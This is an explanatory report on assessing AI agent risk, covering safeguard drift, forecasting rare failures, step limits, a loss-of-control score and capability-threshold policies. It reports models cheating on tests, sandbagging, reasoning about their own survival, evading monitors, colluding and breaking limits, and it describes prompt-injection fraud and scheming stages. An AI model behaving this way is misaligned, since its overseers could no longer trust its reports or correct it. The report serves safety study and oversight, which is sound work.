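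| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts down an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful |
| Causal scenarios | The approval procedure takes too long, or the alert arrives late |

The analyst derives the first constraint almost mechanically, by reversing the wording of the hazard. If the mismatch has already caused a loss, a further constraint requires the company to stop the model, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm and keep the model switched off until the company has validated the safeguards against the ability the model has shown.

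To find unsafe control actions, the analyst first draws a diagram of who controls what. In this company, the safety team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. Commands pass down the diagram and information passes up. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be dangerous: it could never be given, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long.

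The researchers found problems of the first three kinds with the safety team's power to shut down an agent. The team might not act when the agent is producing harmful output, might act too late, or might shut down an agent that is working normally. An unnecessary shutdown could interrupt a task halfway and corrupt files. It could also make staff slower to trust the next alarm.

Fillingham and colleagues argued in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome with AI, because people and AI systems work at such different speeds. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into a six-hour session. If the monitoring software reads the session only when it ends, and a person sees the alert half an hour later, the change has been in place for five and a half hours. By then, other automated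 systems may have built on it, so shutting down the agent would not undo the harm. The half-hour delay is the one OpenAI has reported for reviews of its own coding agents, according to Carlucci and colleagues. Some developers also use software that can block a risky action immediately, at least for their most autonomous agents.

The scenarios are useful because different causes of the same delay need different remedies. If the alert arrives late, the company could monitor sessions as they run. If the alert arrives promptly but a manager has to approve the shutdown, faster monitoring won't help, and the company would do better to let whoever is on duty stop the agent and explain afterwards.

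The constraint itself is harder to apply because it requires safeguards to match the model's autonomy "at all times" but provides no way to measure either. A company would first have to decide what counts as a match. For instance, it might let an agent work alone only on tasks no longer than those on which it had tested its monitoring.

### How working safeguards wear down

In most of the STPA scenarios, someone gives a command wrongly, late or not at all. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is for analysing harm that can develop even when everyone does their job acceptably. The analyst divides the work into functions and records what starts each one, what it produces, what it uses up, what must be in place beforehand, what regulates it and how much time it has. The analyst then traces what happens when several functions are at the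 poorer end of their normal range at the same time.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled four everyday functions. A developer sets the agent a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. These policies affect all four everyday functions, so every safeguard can weaken at about the same time if the policies become lax.

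In what the researchers call correlated drift, staff grant exceptions to permissions over several months, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the combined effect can be large. Suppose that a flawed change has to get past three checks, each of which misses one flaw in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. One flawed change in 1,000 gets through. If each check slips to missing one in five, a decline too small to prompt an investigation, eight in 1,000 get through. If the agent also writes twice as much code with the same share of flaws, sixteen times as many flawed changes reach the company's systems as before.

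A mismatch can also appear suddenly if the company replaces its model with a better one but keeps monitors tuned to the old model. This is the hazard from the STPA example, and it can arise without anyone breaking a rule.

The agent reads the existing code before each task, and over time it will have written more of that code, including the tests and documentation. If it habitually forgets to handle empty files, for example, its tests may leave them out too. Reviewers who compare new code with old code will then see nothing unusual.

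In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and is less likely to ask whether the intention was right. The researchers think this affects careful reviewers with plenty of time as well as hurried ones. A company could test this fairly easily by hiding the explanation from half its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

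FRAM has some limits here. Analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are meant to work. The method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. Analysts normally treat technology as predictable when using FRAM, but the researchers had to drop this assumption for an AI agent.

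They discarded two patterns that had looked promising. One was unrealistic given the company's existing safeguards, and the other was ordinary software quality management. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests they didn't keep everything the method produced.

### How much weight the findings can bear

All three methods depend on the analyst's judgement. The researchers acknowledge that another team with the same documents could draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which they think make judgements easier to inspect but don't remove the need for them. They don't report having a second team repeat the analysis, which would have shown how much the results depend on who does the work.

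The wider evidence on reliability is not very encouraging. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues called for further tests in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, after three systems-based methods had shown only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks. Leveson and Thomas are much more positive about STPA, writing that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and at lower cost. But they wrote the method's handbook, and a method that finds more scenarios doesn't necessarily find the ones that will happen.

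Using language models adds another source of variation. One instance generated about 250 scenarios for the STPA analysis, the researchers checked them, and another instance grouped them into 35 general types. Language models also helped read the documents for STECA and suggest patterns for FRAM. The researchers warn that this may have skewed which possibilities they considered, and they describe the scenarios and patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

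None of the methods produces a probability, and the researchers deliberately don't rank their findings. A company choosing between faster monitoring and more reviewers could not use the study to decide. Ranking the findings would take figures that only the company has, such as how many alerts it receives and how often reviewers miss a flaw. Some remedies take so little effort that they don't need a ranking, such as naming a person who can pause a model and a deputy to cover when that person is asleep.

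The findings about governance also depend on what companies choose to publish. An AI company may have someone who maintains its access policy but never have mentioned it, so the researchers describe the gaps as findings about the public record. Combining several companies' documents could also make the record look better than it is for any one of them. If only one developer describes a safeguard, the imaginary company has it, and the analysis won't show that the others may not.

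To find out which gaps are real, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers apply the methods internally and that regulators consider requiring more disclosure. A company could say in one sentence who can pause a model. Drift is harder to disclose, because a description of the safeguards would read the same before and after they had weakened. To detect it, someone has to track figures over time, such as the share of sessions the company monitors, the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

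Current AI laws don't generally require developers to disclose such figures, and publishing them in full could help attackers. The researchers therefore suggest that companies publish summaries and give the complete data in confidence to an auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or an outside contractor. The auditor would need the figures regularly, since one good quarter wouldn't show whether the safeguards were still working as the company's use of agents grew.

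## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The analysis of the AI company's coding agent produced no probabilities, partly because nobody knows how often such an agent would damage the code. One way to find out is to run an agent many times and count its failures. This works well for common failures, but a rare failure may never appear in a test yet happen regularly once many people use the system.

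Suppose a system fails on average once in 100,000 queries. A developer who tests it on 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failures (0.99999^1,000 ≈ 0.99). If customers then send ten million queries, she should expect about 100 failures. These would do little harm if they were garbled replies, but serious harm if each one emptied a customer's bank account.

### What a test with no failures shows

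If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

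After 1,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million queries. The purchasing agent handled forty invoices in its first week without a mistake, but its error rate could still be as high as 7.5%. To show that it pays the wrong account less than once in 100,000 invoices, the firm would need 300,000 trials without a wrong payment. At 2,000 invoices a month, that would take more than twelve years.

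The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the firm made its test invoices from ten templates, it has learned much less than it would have from the same number of independent invoices.

### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

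A language model normally picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. An ordinary test records one answer per query and marks it as safe or unsafe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This can show that two queries that both produced refusals have very different risks.

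A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones. For one exact answer, she can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For example, if the four words of an answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.009. This takes much less computation than sampling, but it doesn't count other wordings of the same answer.

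Models often have a small chance of answering a request harmfully even when their most likely answer is harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

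Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast three things:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer. For n queries, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

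Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them produces it is 63%.

### Extending the tail

The most dangerous query in a test of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 query. A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include a one-in-100,000 query, which the tester hasn't seen. To estimate how dangerous it will be, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in the test:

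1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. They convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but spreads out very small probabilities, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. They take the ten highest scores and match each with S, the share of queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000, S runs from about 1% down to about 0.1%.
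4. They fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. They convert the score back into a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a nearly straight line for the largest values.

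The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar regularity. This is an intuition, so support for the method has to come from the accuracy of its forecasts.

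An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the fit to a 1,000-query test gives the one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
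| One in 100 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 0.2%) | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about 1.7%) | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer per query would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But in a deployment of 100,000 queries, she should expect the worst query to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts (1.7%). This forecast is sensitive to the slope, which is estimated from only ten points. If another sample of queries had led her to estimate that the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, she would forecast a rate of about 0.6% for the worst query.

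### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. For worst-query risk, the small samples had 100 to 1,000 queries and the large ones had 10,000 to 90,000.

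They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads the extremes off that curve. These are the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong:

| Quantity | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

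The tail method was clearly better, but its typical error was still large, at a factor of 47, and individual errors varied widely. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. To produce that average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute difference between forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. Larger tests helped. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

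The direction of an error also matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for the key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The experiment was still not a small test, since it required at least a million answers per topic, although much of that sampling was for checking the forecasts.

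A second set of experiments is more relevant to agents. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions, like those a business might give an AI assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had led the model to choose the harmful option, they used the tail method to predict how often instructions in the larger set would do so. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell curve. However, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, choosing an answer from a list is very different from taking a series of actions with real tools.

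They also never extrapolated by more than about a thousandfold, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in one of their experiments the forecasts tended to be too high, with an error that grew with the length of the forecast.

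### Cheaper estimates of rare events

Since 2025, researchers have concentrated on estimating small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight the answers to correct for the change. If the altered version is 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so a firm that rents a closed model from a developer can't use it.

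*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model shows a rare behaviour, using only the model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and generates variations that are at least as bad. It then repeats the process with a stricter standard. If one prompt in ten passes each of three rounds and a fifth of the last group show the target behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues used the method to study how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generate extremely long answers that waste computing power. Some estimates took only 200 queries.

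However, the probability refers to prompts that a random procedure assembles from another model's vocabulary, which may not resemble anything a customer would type. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour will be in use. They mention that OpenAI has a simulation based on realistic conversations, but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

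These methods could provide inputs for the 2025 forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests extrapolating from more precise estimates for individual queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds tools for studying what rare outputs have in common, which would help a developer prevent them. More precise estimates would reduce the noise in the ten points that determine the line, but they can't show whether the line stays straight beyond the test.

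### The effect of a step limit

So far, each trial has been one query and one answer. An agent takes many steps, and testers normally stop it after a fixed number. This limit can greatly change the measured failure rate, even if the agent behaves the same way.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models loss of control with a method that medical researchers use when patients could die from several causes. A run can end because the agent finishes its task, stops safely or causes an effect outside its approved limits. These outcomes compete, because an agent that has stopped safely can't then break its limits. Statisticians call the chance of each outcome at a given step, if the run is still going, its "hazard". "Per-step chance" is clearer here because safety engineers use "hazard" differently.

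Suppose that an agent has a task it can't complete. At each step, it has a 1% chance of loss of control and a 9% chance of stopping safely. The chance of loss of control is 1% at the first step. It is 0.9% at the second, because only 90% of runs get that far, then 0.81% at the third, and so on. With a limit of K steps, the total is:

chance of loss of control = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e is the per-step chance of loss of control, and h is the per-step chance that the run ends for any reason. In the example, e is 0.01 and h is 0.1. A tester who allows 5 steps will measure a failure rate of 4.1%, and one who allows 50 will measure 9.9%. If the testers publish only these figures, the same agent will look more than twice as dangerous in the second test as in the first.

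A short limit can also hide a real difference. Suppose another agent has the same 1% chance of loss of control at each step but only a 1% chance of stopping safely:

| Step limit | Stops safely 9% of the time | Stops safely 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 31.8% |
| None | 10% | 50% |

After 5 steps, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. With no step limit, one is five times as likely to lose control as the other, only because it is less likely to give up. A tester who recorded how often each agent stopped safely would have seen the difference early.

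Few testers publish enough to do this. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. Only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome, and 79 didn't distinguish running out of steps from failing. None provided everything needed to estimate the full set of per-step chances. Bouke designed the audit around his own model, and a second reader's agreement with his coding was only moderate on some questions. These limitations probably don't change the conclusion, because the counts are so lopsided.

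An organisation can also use the formula to limit how many steps an agent takes per run. If it will accept a 5% chance of loss of control per run, it could let the first agent take up to 6 steps. This assumes that the chance per step stays constant, which may not be true. An agent may become more likely to try a forbidden route after every permitted one has failed, or it may behave differently if it knows how many steps remain.

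### Attempts and opportunities

The per-step chance of loss of control depends on the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs but carried one out in 41%. With looser permissions, the same model might have committed twice as many violations.

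Bouke describes another study in which the researchers recorded no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs. The software blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have occurred however often the agents tried. The rule of three would put the rate of unauthorised use below about 0.36%, but that bound would apply to an agent behind the same barrier, not to a purchasing agent that can send a bank transfer whenever its model generates the request.

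Giving an agent an easy way to stop can affect how often it misbehaves as much as a barrier does. When researchers gave GPT-5 coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, it cheated on 54% of them. When they let it refer a task to a person, it cheated on 9%. It isn't clear whether the option gave the model an alternative to cheating or changed its behaviour more generally, but if the test included such an option and the product didn't, the forecast would be far too low.

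### A score for loss of control

Counting failures requires a setting in which the failure can happen, and nobody can let an agent escape human control to see how often it does so. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict it from simpler tests. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control, and combined three measurements:

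- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and telling users what they want to hear.
- Harm-enabling capability covers acting autonomously, cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of being monitored, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitor.

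The researchers measure these 13 aspects with 29 sets of test tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They average the scores within each of the three factors, then multiply the averages. A model with averages of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.112. A low score on any one factor therefore pulls the total down, as it should if loss of control needs all three.

The researchers scored 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They then tested the same models as agents in simulated environments covering four areas of risk: altering themselves or their training without permission, undermining rival agents, pursuing hidden aims, and joining with other agents to get around restrictions. Each area had five scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitoring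 model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Because there are so few models, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the calculation treats the models as independent and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57 overall and between 0.51 and 0.64 within the four areas. The score is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting which scenarios will cause a particular model to fail.

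The breakdown has some practical value. Huang and colleagues retrained one Qwen model on the three motives where it had scored worst, and its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate further, to 22%.

The score may not predict anything outside the simulations. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list. When a short test measures deception and a scenario requires it, a correlation between the results is unsurprising. The correlation shows that the short tests and the long ones measure related things, but not that real losses of control would follow the same pattern.

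Some of the scenarios also push the agent towards the harm. In one, the agent's instructions include secretly keeping a copy of malicious software. An agent that does so may just be obedient, which is a different problem from having a motive of its own. The results also depend on the monitor. GPT-4.1 both monitored the agents and helped to judge whether they had done the harmful thing, so its errors could affect both parts of the definition of failure. A better monitor would lower the failure rates and might change the ranking.

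The score also fits some deployments badly. If nobody checks the purchasing agent's transfers until morning, it can empty the account overnight without evading anyone. A low score for monitoring evasion would still lower its total, even though that ability makes no difference here. A correlation also doesn't convert a score into a failure rate. A developer whose model scores 0.17 knows that it did worse than most of the others, but not whether to expect one failure in a thousand runs or one in a million.

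A much stronger test would be to publish new models' scores before release and later compare them with independently recorded incidents. Real incidents are rare and companies report them inconsistently, so this would take years. Until then, the score is most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

### When deployment doesn't resemble the test

All of these methods assume that the test resembles deployment. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly, drawing the test and deployment queries from the same source and changing only the number. They suggest using past queries or a small public trial to make the test realistic. That is sensible for a chatbot whose customers ask much the same things every month, but less convincing for agents.

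Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A firm that tested its agent on neatly written emails might therefore measure a very different failure rate from the one it would see with its suppliers' actual emails. Testing a wide range of wordings would help. But some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, and more sampling does not correct for that.

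New tools create a bigger gap because they add actions that the agent couldn't take before. In a comparison Bouke reports, models broke a rule in up to 85% of cases when they had tools and in none when they could only write text. Extrapolating from the text-only results would not have predicted the 85%, because the ten highest scores would all have come from a setting where the failure was impossible. The same problem arises when the firm gives the purchasing agent payment rights, since the earlier trials contain no payments.

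The conditions an agent works under can change during a long run even if nobody decides to change them. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* reports an experiment in which agents broke their limits in 87% of runs when the summary left out what they were authorised to do. A customer who leaves an agent working all night will probably trigger such a summary, but a tester who stops every run after ten steps may never see one.

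Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their queries. Suppose the firm tests its agent on 10,000 emails and none leads to a wrong payment. The rule of three puts the failure rate for emails of that kind below 0.03%. But a fraudster could set up his own copy of the agent, try 500 versions of a hidden instruction, and send the firm only the one that worked. The failure rate for that email might be close to 100%. Jones and colleagues limited their experiments to attackers who don't adapt in this way.

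The firm can include adaptive attacks in its tests by hiring someone to break the agent and giving her time to learn from each attempt. This would measure the effort needed to break the agent, such as three days or 2,000 attempts, rather than a failure rate per email. To calculate the risk, the firm would still need to estimate how many fraudsters would make that effort, and this estimate would have the same problems as SaferAI's estimates of attackers.

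Test results for single agents are hard to combine when the agents interact. If the purchasing agents in the firm's forty branches act independently and each has a 4.1% chance of loss of control, the chance that the firm loses control of at least one is 1 − 0.959^40, or 81%. Bouke shows that if the agents are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 4.1% to 100%. At the low end, the agents all fail in the same circumstances, so failures would be rare but each would involve all forty agents. The range holds only if working together leaves each agent's 4.1% chance unchanged. If one agent can tell the others about a way around the payment limit, the figure from testing a single agent no longer applies.

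Forecasting is still useful, but these problems favour forecasts that look only a short way ahead and that someone will check. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. The firm could do something similar by starting the agent in one branch, forecasting the number of wrong payments in the next four, and expanding to forty only if the forecast holds. Each stage would use real suppliers and real tools, and a badly wrong forecast would be a reason to stop while most branches still had their clerks. If the firm changes the agent's tools or lets agents in different branches communicate, it should discard the old forecast and start again with one branch.

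## Warnings set below the capability thresholds

A forecast of rare failures is more useful if someone has decided in advance what to do if the result is alarming. Large AI developers make some of these decisions in the safety policies that set their capability thresholds. A developer that looks only for the dangerous capability itself may find it before the safeguards are ready, so some researchers want these policies to include earlier warnings.

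### How a threshold policy works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical policy. It works in five steps:

1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. The current ones are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each must have a plausible path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
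2. It sets two levels for each danger. At High, a model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse. At Critical, it opens a route with no precedent.
3. It tests each new frontier model, using automated tests with pass marks chosen beforehand. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best available tools. Experts can investigate further if the results are unclear.
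4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.
5. OpenAI applies the safeguards for that level. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The best argument for thresholds is that they tie expensive measures to evidence that a model needs them. OpenAI's costly new monitoring, for example, would be wasted on a model that can barely write a working program. Thresholds also let people agree on a rule even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who thinks such models are decades away can accept a promise to stop when one appears, because she doesn't expect to have to stop soon. And a company can make that promise before it has a finished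 product that it badly wants to sell.

### Precursory capabilities and zones

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, accept that capability thresholds are necessary but want warnings well before models reach them. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They propose splitting each dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. They compare this to robbing a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which requires knowledge of lock mechanisms and good hand-eye coordination, and before any of that he must be able to see or feel the vault.

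The skills then go into zones according to their distance from the danger. Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Slightly simplified, their zones are:

| Zone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself, and about the fact that others can affect it |
| 2 | Achieve goals, and reason that its goals differ from those of the people overseeing it |
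| 3 | Reason that discovery would make success less likely, so it needs to evade or weaken oversight |
| 4 | Achieve goals covertly, hide its abilities in tests ("sandbagging") and fake good intentions |
| 5 | Do the same under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game its evaluations without anyone noticing |

The skills in each zone depend on those in earlier zones. For instance, a system can't work out that it needs to undermine oversight unless it can reason that people can affect it. A tester who finds the skills in zone 3 therefore knows which ones to look for next, and can start designing oversight that would still work if those skills appeared. Pistillo and Stix present the table as an illustration and don't claim it is complete.

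Some of these skills have since appeared in tests. Apollo tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex before its release in February 2026 and found that it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This behaviour belongs in zone 4. But Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour overall, so a system's zone may not indicate how often it uses the skills it has.

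### Sharing the warnings

An early warning is of little use to a government that learns of it after the release. OpenAI made GPT-4o available on 14 May 2024 and published its safety report on 8 August, twelve weeks later. In the same year, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to share more detailed information with "trusted actors". Pistillo and Stix make four recommendations for putting this promise into practice:

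1. Developers should report a precursory capability when they first identify it in tests, before deployment.
2. The reports should go to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models.
3. The institutes should protect the information more strictly as the capability gets closer to the danger level, and classify it as secret if necessary.
4. Institutes in different countries should warn each other, provided the recipient can keep the information secure.

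One objection is that news of a rival's progress could make developers race. For this reason, other researchers had suggested that companies wait until deployment to share details. Pistillo and Stix reply that an institute doesn't compete with the companies and can keep their reports confidential. They also point out that most institutes have no power to punish companies, which should make companies more candid. The EU's AI Office does have that power, so they suggest separating the staff who receive the reports from those who enforce the law, or protecting companies that report in good faith.

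The weakness of this arrangement is that an institute without powers can respond to a warning by running its own tests and advising its government, but it can't make the developer wait.

### A common standard

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) argues that every developer should use the same list of precursory capabilities. Critics had complained that existing policies were vague, covered too few risks and were hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provided it. They would find it easier to agree on whether the model had a narrower skill.

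Pistillo wants companies to start with an informal agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and then wants standards organisations to refine it. He also wants policies to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. No leading developer had published one when he wrote. In November 2026, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new internal processes.

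Pistillo takes seriously the objection that a shared list would be incomplete, disputed and out of date. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. An ability that doubles every four months would double nine times in that period, growing 512-fold, so the finished standard might describe skills that every model had long ago. He proposes starting with the parts that experts already agree on and updating the list continually. That seems workable for an industry agreement, but much less so for a formal standard.

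### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High capability for cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the classification because the model had passed all of its "canary thresholds", pass marks that signal that the real threshold may be close.

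OpenAI had arrived at these by a route much like the one Pistillo and Stix recommend. It studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It linked each skill to a test:

- Professional hacking puzzles test whether the model can find and exploit flaws. They follow scripted paths and test separate skills, so they don't show whether a model can run a whole campaign.
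- CVE-Bench tests consistency, using real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor, but flaws in operating systems matter more to serious attackers.
- Cyber Range tests complete attacks on an imitation network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. The network has few distractions and no defenders who might notice the attack and interrupt it.

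OpenAI considered success on all three necessary for High but not sufficient. Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, support this caution. Its *Model Evaluation* reports strong performance on well-defined tasks, but the model completed none of the longer scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The model may not have reached High. If so, the false alarm had fairly minor consequences, since OpenAI still released the model, with monitoring and with identity checks for people who often used its riskier abilities.

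There were earlier and later signs as well:

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below High in cybersecurity, but models should cross that level "in the near future" |
| 5 February 2026 | It is treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, is Critical |
| 18 August | It has paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run is still on hold |
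| 1 September | Astra is Critical; the largest run restarted on 28 August |

OpenAI's November forecast came true in about three months. The High designation came almost seven months before the Critical one, which gave the company time to build and test safeguards against customers who might misuse its models. OpenAI says it strengthened these safeguards with every launch. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

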